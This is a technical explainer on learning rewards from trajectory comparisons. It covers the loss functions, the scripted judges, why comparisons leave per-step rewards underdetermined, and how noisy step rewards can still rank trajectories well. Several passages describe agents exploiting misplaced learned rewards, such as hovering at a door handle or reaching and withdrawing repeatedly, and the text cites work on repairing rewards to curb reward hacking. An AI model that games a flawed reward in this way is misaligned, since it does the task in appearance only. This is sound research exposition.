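# Do learned reward models assign credit step by step? Comparing predicted with true rewards along trajectories

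## Reward models trained on comparisons of trajectories

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to act so that it collects a high total of numerical rewards. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write the rewards as a formula, so preference-based reinforcement learning uses comparisons instead. A judge, human or automatic, looks at two stretches of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns from many such choices to assign rewards, and the agent trains on those rewards. Because the judge compares whole stretches but the network assigns a reward to every moment within them, the network can match the judge's choices and still assign the wrong rewards to individual moments.

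One task in Meta-world, a collection of manipulation benchmarks, is to open a door with a simulated robot arm. At each time step, the simulator gives the agent a *state*, which includes the positions of the gripper and the door handle. The agent chooses an *action*, a small motor command, and the simulator moves to the next state. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt at the task, and a *segment* is a piece of a trajectory. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021), a widely used algorithm that learns rewards from comparisons, uses segments of 10 steps for the Meta-world tasks and 50 steps for walking and running tasks. A reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the *return* of a trajectory or segment is the sum of those numbers. The *reward model* is a learned reward function. Below,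 $r$ is the true reward of a step and $\hat r$ is the reward model's prediction of it.

### From a judgement to a loss function

The version of the method that uses deep neural networks goes back to Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. To turn the answers into a training signal they borrowed the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores out of paired comparisons. Write $\hat G(\sigma) = \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the predicted return of a segment $\sigma$. The predicted probability that the judge prefers segment $\sigma^1$ to segment $\sigma^0$ is

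$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{e^{\hat G(\sigma^1)}}{e^{\hat G(\sigma^1)} + e^{\hat G(\sigma^0)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\hat G(\sigma^1) - \hat G(\sigma^0))}}.$$

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference between the two predicted returns. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap in points between two players predicts how often one beats the other.

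Training adjusts the network to make the judge's actual answers probable. Let $y$ be 1 if the judge chose $\sigma^1$, 0 if the judge chose $\sigma^0$, and one half for a tie. The cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the labelled pairs, is

$$L = -\big[\, y \log \hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) + (1-y) \log \hat P(\sigma^0 \succ \sigma^1) \,\big].$$

The loss on a pair is about 0.05 if the model assigned 95% probability to the segment the judge chose, and about 3 if it assigned 95% to the other segment.

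Both formulas depend on the rewards of single steps only through their sum over each segment. Suppose a segment has five steps. In segment A the gripper reaches the handle, grips it and pulls the door open, and the true rewards are 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, which add up to 5. In segment B the arm waves about, and the true rewards add up to 2. The judge picks A. Suppose also that two reward models both predict a return of 2 for segment B. For segment A, the first predicts the true rewards, while the second predicts 2, 2, 1, 0, 0, which rewards the reaching and not the pulling. Both predictions for A add up to 5, so both models give A a 95% probability of being preferred and have the same loss. This comparison therefore can't distinguish the two models, though others might.

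The algorithm that trains the policy works on a finer scale. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard method that keeps a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the return the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Leaving aside a term that encourages varied actions, SAC reduces the squared error

$$\big( Q(s_t,a_t) - \hat r(s_t,a_t) - \gamma V(s_{t+1}) \big)^2,$$

where $V$ is the estimated value of the next state and $\gamma$, 0.99 in PEBBLE, makes later rewards count slightly less. Every stored step goes into this expression with its own predicted reward, and the segment sums appear nowhere. An agent that trained on the faulty model above might well do better by hovering in front of the handle than by pulling it.

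Judges compare short segments rather than single steps because segment labels are more useful for training. Christiano and colleagues found that people compare short clips nearly as fast as single states, and that the clips help the learner significantly more. Lee and colleagues used an automatic judge on a four-legged walking task and found that labels on longer segments produced better policies than labels on single steps, which they attributed to the extra context. The reward model must then infer the reward for each step from labels on whole segments.

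### The scripted judge

With a human judge nobody can look up the correct reward of a step, because nobody has access to the reward function in a person's head, if there is one. Most research on the subject therefore uses a different set-up. The experimenter takes a benchmark task that already has a reward function written into it, hides that function from the agent, and has a script answer the queries. The script adds up the true rewards of both segments and prefers the larger sum:

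$$y = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \sum_t r(s^1_t,a^1_t) > \sum_t r(s^0_t,a^0_t), \quad \text{otherwise } y = 0.$$

The reward model learns only from these labels, and the experimenter can then check the model against the hidden reward, called the *ground-truth reward*. A script also labels each comparison immediately, whereas the human contractors used by Christiano and colleagues took three to five seconds for a typical query and between half an hour and five hours for an experiment.

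*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turned this set-up into a benchmark and added judges with human-like faults. One flips 10% of its answers. Another chooses at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it often errs when two segments are close. A short-sighted judge gives more weight to the last steps of a segment, and others declare ties or refuse to compare two poor segments. PEBBLE often did badly with the judges that gave wrong labels. The faultless judge is the most useful for studying single steps, because its labels are always correct about the returns, so bad labels cannot explain any mistakes about the steps. It is also a best case, since human judges may not add up rewards at all.

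Even correct labels carry limited information. The script gives the same answer whether two returns differ slightly or greatly, so no single label shows the size of the gap. Labels also don't determine the level of the rewards, because when two segments have equal length, adding a constant to every step raises both sums equally and leaves their difference unchanged. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the predicted rewards to a mean of zero and a constant spread before training the policy. Lee and colleagues squashed the network's output for each step into the range from −1 to 1. In both cases the predictions have their own scale, which matters when comparing them with the true rewards.

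### The loop in PEBBLE

PEBBLE alternates between training the reward model and training the policy. Before the first query, the agent explores for 10,000 steps, with an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited. Without this exploration, the first segments would show little but random twitching, and a judge could say nothing useful about them. On the door task, the loop then runs as follows.

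1. The agent acts in the simulator and stores each step in a replay buffer, a memory of past experience that holds the state, the action, the predicted reward and the next state.
2. Every 2,400 steps the algorithm draws 64 pairs of segments from this experience and puts them to the judge. By default it looks for pairs on which the current reward model is close to undecided.
3. The algorithm adds the answers to the stored comparisons and trains the reward model on them with the cross-entropy loss. PEBBLE keeps three such networks side by side for stability.
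4. The algorithm goes back through the whole replay buffer and overwrites every stored reward with the new model's prediction.
5. SAC trains the policy on steps drawn from the relabelled buffer, the agent acts again, and the loop starts over.

The fourth step, relabelling, was PEBBLE's main practical advance. Earlier work had relied on methods that learn only from fresh experience, because old experience carried rewards from an outdated model. Relabelling updates those rewards, so the agent can reuse all of its experience. With 64 queries, each comparing two 10-step segments, the judge sees at most 1,280 steps and gives 64 labels. The reward model must then use the labels gathered so far to predict a reward for every step in the buffer, most of which no judge has seen. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the feedback covered less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

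The resulting policies can be very good. With 1,400 labels from the scripted judge, PEBBLE scored as well on locomotion tasks as SAC did with the true reward. It also matched SAC on all six Meta-world tasks that Lee and colleagues tried, including the door task.

### Ordering trajectories and rewarding steps

Those scores, the trained policy's true return or its success rate, are the usual measures in the field. They measure the policy and reflect the reward model only indirectly, together with everything else in the training loop. Examining the reward model itself can involve checking whether it orders trajectories correctly and whether it rewards the right steps.

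*Trajectory-level accuracy* is the share of trajectory pairs in which the model predicts the larger return for the trajectory with the larger true return. Guessing scores 50%. The measure is close to what the loss trains for. Calculating it requires only the judge's choice between the trajectories in each pair, not the individual rewards, so it is available even when the judge is human. It is most informative on pairs that the model did not train on.

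*Step-level credit* is the way the reward model spreads a trajectory's return over its individual state-action pairs. Checking it requires the ground-truth reward at each step, which is available when the judge is scripted. One can then run a policy, record $r$ and $\hat r$ at every time step, and compare the two series. Lee and colleagues made this comparison by eye in the B-Pref benchmark, plotting both rewards over time for a walking robot and for an arm sweeping a block into a hole. They described the learned reward as reasonably well aligned with the true one apart from its scale, but did not quantify the agreement in those plots.

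In *Reward Learning with Trees*, Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022) trained reward models in a flight simulator where one aircraft has to follow, chase or land beside another. They correlated predicted with true rewards step by step, and separately compared the predicted ranking of trajectories with the true one. The two measures did not move together exactly during training, and models that ranked trajectories equally well could differ in how well they predicted the rewards of individual steps. Some of the reward models were decision trees, which use simple rules to sort each step into one of about twenty leaves and give every step in a leaf the same reward. On two of the three tasks, the better trees predicted the judge's choices more accurately than neural networks did, but agents trained on the neural networks came closer to the performance achievable with the true reward. This result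 is a warning against judging a reward model by its accuracy on comparisons, though the evidence is a little weaker because accuracy was measured on the same comparisons the models had trained on.

Trees can be inspected, and one in the paper contains a misplaced reward that is easy to trace. In the chase task, the agent should keep a distance of 20 from the other aircraft. Over all the recorded steps, this tree's predictions had a correlation of 0.90 with the true reward. But one leaf held only a single time step, at which the distance was more than 73, and that step came from the eighth-best trajectory in the data. The method sets a leaf's reward by averaging the estimated per-step returns of the trajectories that pass through it. Only one trajectory passed through this leaf, so a poor step received that trajectory's high score. One step among thousands has no visible effect on the correlation,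 but this one shows how a correct evaluation of a whole trajectory can lead to a wrong reward for one of its steps.

### The older credit assignment problem

"Credit assignment" has a longer history in reinforcement learning, where it means something else. In 1961, Marvin Minsky raised the problem of finding out which of the many decisions leading to a success mattered. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes it as learning, from limited experience, how much an action influences a later outcome. The survey gives the example of a small environment where the reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 everywhere else, and the first move determines whether the agent will get there. The agent receives the reward for every step but not the value of its actions, which is the return it can expect after taking each one.

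In preference-based learning, the agent isn't given the rewards. Suppose the true reward in the door task is 1 when the door is open and 0 before that. Gripping the handle then has a reward of 0 but a high value. An agent that is given the rewards has to learn this value, which is the classic credit assignment problem. A reward model trained on comparisons has to learn the rewards, and only from which attempts the judge preferred. If it assigns a positive reward to gripping the handle, it has the reward wrong, even though gripping was a sensible action.

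The difference affects which remedies for the classic problem apply here. Return redistribution, a family of such methods, takes a known reward that arrives late and divides it among the earlier steps so that the agent can learn from it sooner. Verma and Metcalf (2024), in *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that a reward model already produces a reward at every step, but the judge's feedback comes late, once per segment. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PRIMT*, call this a mismatch of granularity between the label and the reward.

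A training run such as PEBBLE's has both problems. SAC estimates the value of each action from rewards that the reward model predicts, and it cannot distinguish a misplaced reward from a correct one. Verma and Metcalf expect rewards to be misplaced whenever labels are scarce, because many reward functions give the preferred trajectory the higher return. Training selects one of these functions more or less arbitrarily, and that function may get the returns right but distribute them wrongly over the steps.

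## Why trajectory comparisons do not fix the reward of each step

Suppose a robot arm's true reward is 1 for reaching an object and 1 for grasping it, and every recorded trajectory contains as many reaches as grasps. In some trajectories the arm reaches once and grasps once. In others the object slips out of the gripper and the arm does both again. These trajectories have returns of 2 and 4, so a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers the second kind 88% of the time. Any other rewards for the two events that add up to 2 would lead to exactly the same predictions.

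| Reward for (reach, grasp) | Return: one of each | Return: two of each | Return: three reaches, no grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| (0, 2) | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| (5, −3) | 2 | 4 | 15 |

More labels on trajectories like these wouldn't help, since the three functions have the same loss on all of them. They differ only on behaviour missing from the data, as in the last column. An agent trained on the third function would learn to reach repeatedly without grasping. *PAWS* (2026) illustrates the problem with segments that have the same sum but very different values at each step. It proposes updating the policy on whole segments to avoid unreliable credit for single steps.

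### The null space of the comparisons

The example generalises to any reward that is linear in features. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a list of numbers describing a step, and let the reward be $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$ for some weights $w$. In the example, $\phi$ is (1, 0) for a reach and (0, 1) for a grasp, and $w = (1, 1)$. Adding up the features over a segment gives its feature counts $f(\sigma)$, and its return is $w \cdot f(\sigma)$. For each labelled pair, take the difference of the two feature counts, $f(\sigma^1) - f(\sigma^0)$, and make it a row of a matrix $D$. The vector $Dw$ then lists the differences in return for all the pairs, and the predicted preferences depend on nothing else. If a vector $v$ satisfies $Dv = 0$, then

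$$D(w + v) = Dw + Dv = Dw,$$

so adding $v$, or any multiple of it, to the weights changes no prediction. The vectors with this property form the null space of $D$. Its dimension is the number of features minus the number of independent rows. In the example every row has the form $(k, k)$, so $v = (1, -1)$ is in the null space. Subtracting $v$ from the true weights gives (0, 2), and adding it four times gives (5, −3).

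The null space can be large. PEBBLE matched the true reward on locomotion tasks with 1,400 labels, each comparing two segments of 50 steps, so the labels cover up to 140,000 steps. If each step could have its own reward, $D$ would have 140,000 columns and only 1,400 rows, and the labels would leave at least 138,600 dimensions of the reward undetermined. A neural network has less freedom than this, because changing its reward for one step also changes its reward for similar steps.

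Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues developed the formal theory in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022). They treat a source of data as a function from rewards to data, and group together all the rewards that would produce the same data. Even with unlimited data, a learner may infer any reward in the same group as the true one, so the reward is only *partially identifiable*. Whether this matters depends on how the reward will be used. If every reward in the group has the same optimal policies, any of them is enough to find an optimal policy. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) likewise first identifies the rewards that produce the same comparisons, then examines which guarantees still hold.

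### Offset and scale

Adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step does not change the difference in return between two segments of equal length. If the segments have different lengths $L_1$ and $L_0$, the difference shifts by $c(L_1 - L_0)$. With $c = 0.1$, a 60-step segment gains 1 point of return relative to a 50-step one, enough to turn an even choice into a 73% preference for the longer segment. Comparisons of unequal lengths can therefore determine the constant, but most comparisons use equal lengths.

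Adding a constant to every step's reward is harmless if every attempt at the task lasts equally long, because all attempts gain the same amount, but it can reverse the task if the agent's behaviour determines when the attempt ends. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a grid in which each step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every step leaves all preferences between equal-length segments unchanged, but the agent now receives 1 per step and does best by never reaching the goal. In their grid experiments, learning from summed rewards failed catastrophically without a workaround, with both synthetic and human preferences. They suspect this problem is one reason researchers so often give every episode a fixed length. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*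 (2025) reports that adding certain segment pairs to the data reduces the problem, and that the learned rewards then led to near-optimal behaviour more often on every dataset tested.

The comparisons also leave the scale of the rewards undetermined, for a different reason. Suppose the labels contain no errors and some reward function orders every pair correctly. A pair whose predicted returns differ by 2 in the right direction has a loss of about 0.13. Doubling all the rewards lowers that loss to 0.018, and multiplying the original rewards by five lowers it to 0.00005. The same happens on every other pair, so the loss has no minimum and training keeps pushing the rewards further apart. Something other than the data has to limit this growth, such as the bounded output range in PEBBLE. Bewley and colleagues fix the scale by convention, setting the standard deviation of the estimated returns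 equal to the average trajectory length.

A judge's errors can reveal how much two returns differ. If a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model prefers one segment in 88 of 100 repeated comparisons, the two returns differ by about 2, and tripling the rewards would predict far fewer errors than the judge makes. A judge who never errs would prefer that segment every time, whether the difference was 2 or 200. This is why Skalse and colleagues find noisy comparisons more informative than noiseless ones. They add that the result relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. The noise level must also be known, because fewer errors could come from either a more reliable judge or larger differences in reward.

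Without noise, comparisons also leave the relative sizes of rewards uncertain. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning $r_{\text{win}}$ and losing 10. A judge who makes no errors and compares single observed steps always ranks winning above safety and safety above losing. The labels are therefore the same for $r_{\text{win}} = 11$, where the gamble is worth 0.5 on average, and for $r_{\text{win}} = 9$, where it is worth −0.5. The gamble is the better action in the first case and the safe action is better in the second, but no number of these labels can distinguish the two cases.

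### Potential shaping

Another change to the reward can alter every step and still escape notice. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add its discounted change to each step:

$$r'_t = r_t + \big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big].$$

This is *potential shaping*, which Ng and co-workers introduced in 1999. Here $r_t$ is the original reward of step $t$ and $r'_t$ the shaped one, and both may depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. Over a segment of three steps with no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the added terms are

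$$[\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + [\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + [\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] = \Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so only the first and last potentials remain in the sum. Over a segment of $L$ steps with discounting, shaping changes the return by $\gamma^L \Phi(s_L) - \Phi(s_0)$. If the trajectory continues forever, the first term shrinks to zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$. This depends on the starting state and not on the agent's actions, so shaping leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

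Suppose a robot arm opens a door in four steps, with true rewards 0, 0, 0, 3. Let the potential be 0 at the start, then 1, 2 and 3 as the arm approaches, touches and grips the handle, and 0 again once the door is open. Without discounting, the shaped rewards are 1, 1, 1, 0. The return is still 3, but all the credit has moved from the step that opens the door to the three steps before it.

Shaping changes the difference between two segments' returns by the difference between their end-point terms. For segments of equal length, these terms cancel if both segments start in the same state and both end in the same state. They also cancel for complete attempts from one starting state if the potential is 0 in every final state. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) show people pairs of clips of a simulated off-road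 robot with the same start, goal and obstacles. When both clips end at the goal, the labels carry no information about shaping. Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the environment to a chosen state, so their segments generally begin in different states. The end-point terms then usually differ, and the comparisons carry some information about the potential.

Skalse and colleagues work out what remains undetermined about the reward when a learner has unlimited data from different sources. They assume that trajectories are infinitely long and use "noisy" to mean Bradley-Terry noise of a known level. In every case, the rewards of steps that can never occur remain undetermined.

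| Data | What stays free |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with a potential of 0 in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons of segments of every length | Nothing |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least scale, and shaping with the same potential in all starting states |
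| Noiseless comparisons of segments of every length | At least scale; in some environments, any change that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of the step rewards |

The constant offset is a case of shaping here. If the potential is $k$ everywhere, the reward of every step changes by $-(1-\gamma)k$. The third row is less encouraging than it looks because it includes comparisons of a single step with an empty segment. These comparisons determine the step's absolute reward, but experimenters don't ask judges to make them.

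Because shaping preserves the optimal policy, some metrics remove it before comparing a learned reward with the true one. But in PEBBLE, the preference model adds up rewards without discounting, while policy training uses $\gamma = 0.99$. With the shaped door rewards 1, 1, 1, 0, an arm that grips the handle and then holds still gets the same total reward as one that opens the door. Shaping with the correct discount would subtract 0.03 for every step of holding on, which over an endless trajectory would cancel the reward for the approach. A change that doesn't show up in comparisons of undiscounted returns may therefore still affect a policy trained with discounting.

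### Moving credit within a trajectory

Return redistribution, which divides a trajectory's return differently among its steps, is a broader freedom. In a trajectory of $L$ steps, $L - 1$ of the step rewards can take any value, as long as the remaining one keeps the total the same. If no two trajectories shared a step, one could divide each return separately without affecting any comparison of whole trajectories. This ambiguity remains even when the returns are known exactly, and it is separate from random errors that average out over many steps.

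A reward function is more restricted, because it must give the same step the same reward wherever that step occurs. If the data included the exact return of every possible trajectory, the only redistributions left would be those produced by shaping (first row of the table). With fewer trajectories, other redistributions also remain, and they are more dangerous than those from shaping.

In the reach-and-grasp example, suppose the potential is 4 after a reach and 0 everywhere else. Shaping then raises the reward for reaching from 1 to 5 and lowers the reward for grasping from 1 to −3, which gives the third reward function in the example. But shaping also assigns −4 to withdrawing the arm without a grasp. An agent that reaches and withdraws repeatedly would therefore gain a net 1 each time, as it would under the true reward. No recorded trajectory contains a withdrawal, so nothing in the data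 makes the reward model learn this penalty. If the model gives withdrawals a reward of 0 and still gives 5 for reaching, the agent can exploit it by reaching and withdrawing repeatedly, gaining 5 each time.

### What narrows the choice

More varied behaviour removes some of the ambiguity. Suppose a judge also compares a trajectory with two reaches and one grasp to a trajectory with one of each. The difference in feature counts is (1, 0), which is independent of the earlier rows, so the null space of $D$ shrinks to zero. The three reward functions predict that the judge will prefer the extra reach 73%, 50% and 99% of the time, so repeated noisy answers could tell them apart. A single error-free answer could not separate (1, 1) from (5, −3), since both favour the extra reach, but an error-free comparison involving an extra grasp would. Such variety tends to come from an agent's clumsy early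 attempts, since an agent that has mastered the task may reach and grasp in the same order every time.

Shorter segments also help, because they separate events that always occur together in longer ones. A segment that ends between the reach and the grasp contains only the reach. Skalse and colleagues leave open what happens when segments have a minimum and maximum length. In a simple case, one long trajectory has no repeated steps, each step has its own reward, and the preference probabilities are known exactly for all pairs of windows of $L$ consecutive steps. Moving a window forward by one step drops step $t$ and adds step $t + L$, so comparing the two windows gives the difference between the rewards of those two steps. An error is therefore undetectable from these preferences exactly when it repeats every $L$ steps. With $L = 2$, the errors +1, −1, +1, −1 add up to zero in every window.

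An error that repeats every $L$ steps has $L$ free numbers. Single-step windows therefore leave one, the constant offset, while windows of 10 steps leave 10 and windows of 50 steps leave 50. If the experimenter also compares windows of $L + 1$ steps with one another, an undetected error has to repeat both every $L$ and every $L + 1$ steps, so it must be constant on a trajectory of at least $2L$ steps. Each further trajectory adds another $L - 1$ free numbers if it shares no steps with the others and is judged with windows of only one length.

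A function shared across states reduces this number by tying steps in different trajectories together. If a grasp in one trajectory looks like a grasp in another, the model must give them similar rewards, and comparisons involving either provide information about both. The trees of Bewley and colleagues are an extreme case, with about twenty rewards for all the steps in the data. The benefit depends on tying the right steps together. If the features can't distinguish a firm grip from a loose one, the model will give both the same reward however much data it has. Sharing also doesn't help with events that always occur together, as in the reach-and-grasp example, where every trajectory already uses the same two rewards.

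When several reward functions still fit the comparisons, the training method has to choose among them by adding an assumption that the labels can't confirm. Nayak and colleagues state that comparisons "do not uniquely identify the per-step reward function", and they penalise large rewards and abrupt changes from one step to the next. This favours gradual rewards, which suit a robot that should keep clear of obstacles, but not a task whose true reward jumps when a door opens. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a handwritten reward and uses comparisons to correct it. If that reward ranks a pair wrongly, the correction could raise the rewards in the better trajectory or lower those in the worse one. The method favours lowering them, on the assumption that handwritten rewards usually err by being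 too high. Verma and Metcalf's Hindsight PRIOR chooses by estimating how important each state is.

### The case for and against short segments

*SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) points out that short segments are also easier to judge and yield more labels for the same amount of viewing. A judge who watches 1,000 steps can compare 10 pairs of 50-step segments or 50 pairs of 10-step segments.

Very short segments lose other information, however. Knox and colleagues construct a task in which an agent can leave directly or take a detour of two steps. Suppose leaving directly costs 2. The detour is better if each of its steps costs 0.5, but worse if each costs 1.5. A faultless judge of single steps gives the same labels in both cases, because each detour step costs less than leaving directly. Segments of two steps would distinguish the cases, because the judge could compare total costs. But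 for any fixed segment length, Knox and colleagues show how to build a similar task with a longer detour that causes the same problem. Short segments are also uninformative when the reward is rare. If the only reward comes when the door opens, most pairs of short segments have returns of zero, so a judge who adds up rewards has no reason to prefer either.

Human judges face a further difficulty because a short segment often ends before the outcome is clear. Knox and colleagues compare a car speeding towards a wall with one that escapes a crash with a scrape. If the first segment stops just before the impact, it has the higher sum of rewards, yet most people would probably prefer the second. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that such judgements depend on what people expect to happen next. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure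 quickly. One segment moves it one step left, away from the treasure, and another moves it two steps closer. The first has the higher sum of rewards, but a person would normally prefer the second, unless they believe that leaving the grid on the left brings the robot back on the right. A reward model fitted to these choices as if they reflected summed rewards has to assign the expected future reward to the steps the judge saw. The scripted judge avoids this problem because it adds up only the true rewards in each segment.

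Assmus and colleagues quantify the trade-off for a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, without a reward model. They assume that the judge adds an estimate of the future return to the rewards in the segment, and that this estimate is wrong by at most $\nu$. If the judge views $N$ steps in total, the error in the estimated value of a policy is, with probability $1 - \delta$, at most

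$$\frac{\sqrt{(L/N)\,\ln(2/\delta)}}{1-\gamma} + \nu\,\gamma^{L-1}.$$

The first term grows with the segment length $L$, because longer segments mean fewer comparisons. The second shrinks, because the judge's guess concerns a more distant and more heavily discounted future. In tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with segments of 5 to 40 steps and six viewing budgets, the best length increased with the budget, as the formula suggests. The bound concerns the value of policies rather than the rewards of single steps, so it supports the argument about judging and labelling but not the one about identifiability.

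Whole trajectories leave no later steps to guess about. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use them for this reason, to reduce the risk of assuming the wrong model of human preferences. But comparing whole trajectories that start in the same state can no longer reveal shaping. Marklund and Van Roy keep partial trajectories and learn the judge's expectations separately, as a value $V$ of the last state, which they add to the sum of rewards. They prove that this yields a reward aligned with the judge's goals even when the judge is wrong about how the environment works. Individual step rewards may still be ambiguous, however. Adding $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to every reward and subtracting $\Phi$ from $V$ changes a segment's total, including $V$, only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which cancels whenever the two segments start in the same state.

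## How noisy step rewards can still rank trajectories correctly

A reward model can rank trajectories correctly despite errors in its step rewards, even when the comparisons could in principle have revealed those errors. If it overestimates some steps and underestimates others, the errors partly cancel when the rewards are added up, while a real difference in quality between two trajectories accumulates. Over a long trajectory, the accumulated difference can far exceed the remaining error.

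### Averaging over many steps

Let the predicted reward of step $t$ be the true reward plus an error, $\hat r_t = r_t + e_t$. Assume for now that the errors are independent of each other and of the true rewards, with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Take two trajectories of $T$ steps whose average true rewards per step differ by $d$. Their true returns differ by $Td$. Variances of independent errors add up, so the error in each predicted return has variance $Ts^2$, and the error in the difference between the two has variance $2Ts^2$, or a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2T}$. The model ranks the pair wrongly only if this error outweighs $Td$. A sum of many independent errors is close to normally distributed, which gives

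$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{Td}{s\sqrt{2T}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{T}}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The true difference grows in proportion to $T$ and the error only in proportion to $\sqrt T$, so accuracy improves with length.

Suppose $T = 100$, $d = 0.1$ and $s = 0.3$, and the true rewards within a trajectory vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true returns differ by 10, and the error in the predicted difference has a standard deviation of 4.2. The true difference is 2.36 standard deviations from zero, so the model ranks about 99% of such pairs correctly.

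The same predictions look very poor when compared with the true rewards step by step. Their correlation with the true rewards is $0.1/\sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.3^2}$, or about 0.32. Raw R² is one minus the squared error divided by the variance of the true rewards, which gives $1 - 0.09/0.01 = -8$, while predicting the average true reward at every step would give 0.

With 1,000 steps, the error could rise to $s = 0.96$ before accuracy fell below 99%, even though the step correlation would then be only about 0.10. The same error lowers accuracy more on shorter segments. If the average true rewards still differ by 0.1, predictions with $s = 0.3$ rank 95% of pairs of 50-step segments correctly, 77% of pairs of 10-step segments and 59% of pairs of single steps. Accuracy on short segments is therefore a harder test of the step rewards, and it doesn't require access to the true reward.

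Training does little to remove these errors once the model ranks the pairs correctly. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to a predicted reward is the same for every step of a segment. For the preferred segment it is $\hat P - 1$, where $\hat P$ is the probability that the model gives to the judge's choice. Each label therefore pushes all the predicted rewards in that segment up equally, regardless of which ones are too low. When the predicted returns already differ by 10 in the right direction, the size of this derivative is only about 0.00005. Knox and colleagues, who varied the segment length from 1 to 20 steps in synthetic data, similarly say that preferences over longer segments cover more steps but are harder to use.

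### Errors that do not cancel

The 99% depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that any two errors in the same trajectory have a correlation of $\rho = 0.1$. This could happen if the door stands in an unusual position throughout one attempt and the model scores all of its steps slightly too high. The variance of the error in a return is then

$$Ts^2\,\big[1 + (T-1)\rho\big].$$

For 100 steps the bracket equals 10.9, so the errors cancel only about as well as nine independent errors would. The standard deviation of the error in the difference rises from 4.2 to 14, and accuracy falls from 99% to about 76%. Longer trajectories hardly help, because the shared part of the error grows as fast as the true difference. Accuracy cannot exceed $\Phi(d/(s\sqrt{2\rho}))$, which is 77% here, for any $T$.

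The step correlation does not reveal this, because an error shared by the whole trajectory moves the predicted curve up or down without changing its shape, and such shifts don't affect correlation. With the total error variance held fixed, the average correlation within a trajectory rises slightly, from 0.32 to 0.33, while the ranking gets much worse.

Neural networks tend to make similar errors on neighbouring steps, because they give similar rewards to similar states and consecutive states are usually similar. Suppose the correlation between two errors is 0.9 for neighbouring steps, 0.81 for steps two apart, and so on. Over 100 steps, this harms the ranking of trajectories more than the weak correlation between all steps does. Over 1,000 steps, most of the harm disappears because distant steps have almost independent errors.

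| Errors within a trajectory | Accuracy, 100 steps | Accuracy, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 99% | nearly 100% |
| Correlation 0.9 between neighbours, fading with distance | 72% | 96% |
| Correlation 0.1 between all steps | 76% | 77% |

### The choice of test pairs

Accuracy depends just as heavily on how far apart the trajectories are. With independent errors, 100 steps and $s = 0.3$, reducing $d$ from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the same reward model's accuracy from 99% to about 59%. If a test set contains four easy pairs ($d = 0.1$) for every hard one ($d = 0.01$), the model scores 91%. Comparisons between an agent's first attempts and its latest ones tend to be easy. Two attempts by the same well-trained policy are often close, and a policy that is already good needs correct rewards for these small differences to improve further.

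Close pairs are easier to rank when both trajectories pass through some of the same state-action pairs, because the model makes the same errors on the shared steps and these cancel in the comparison. With 80 of 100 steps in common, the model would rank the hard pairs correctly 70% of the time instead of 59%. The predicted rewards on the shared steps may still be badly wrong, but comparing these two trajectories cannot reveal those errors.

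Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measured how much the choice of pairs matters for language models. Their reward models give one score to a whole answer, and a stronger reward model stands in for the ground truth. One model ranked 76.2% of pairs correctly when the answers came from a standard dataset, but only 58.7% when they came from the language model it was meant to train. The drop may be due to the closeness of the answers, but it may also be due to the reward model having been trained on the dataset's answers. Another reward model, trained only on the language model's own answers, scored 63.0% on the dataset pairs and 66.0% on the language model's pairs. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which pairs the reward model was trained and tested on.

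### A network's errors are fixed

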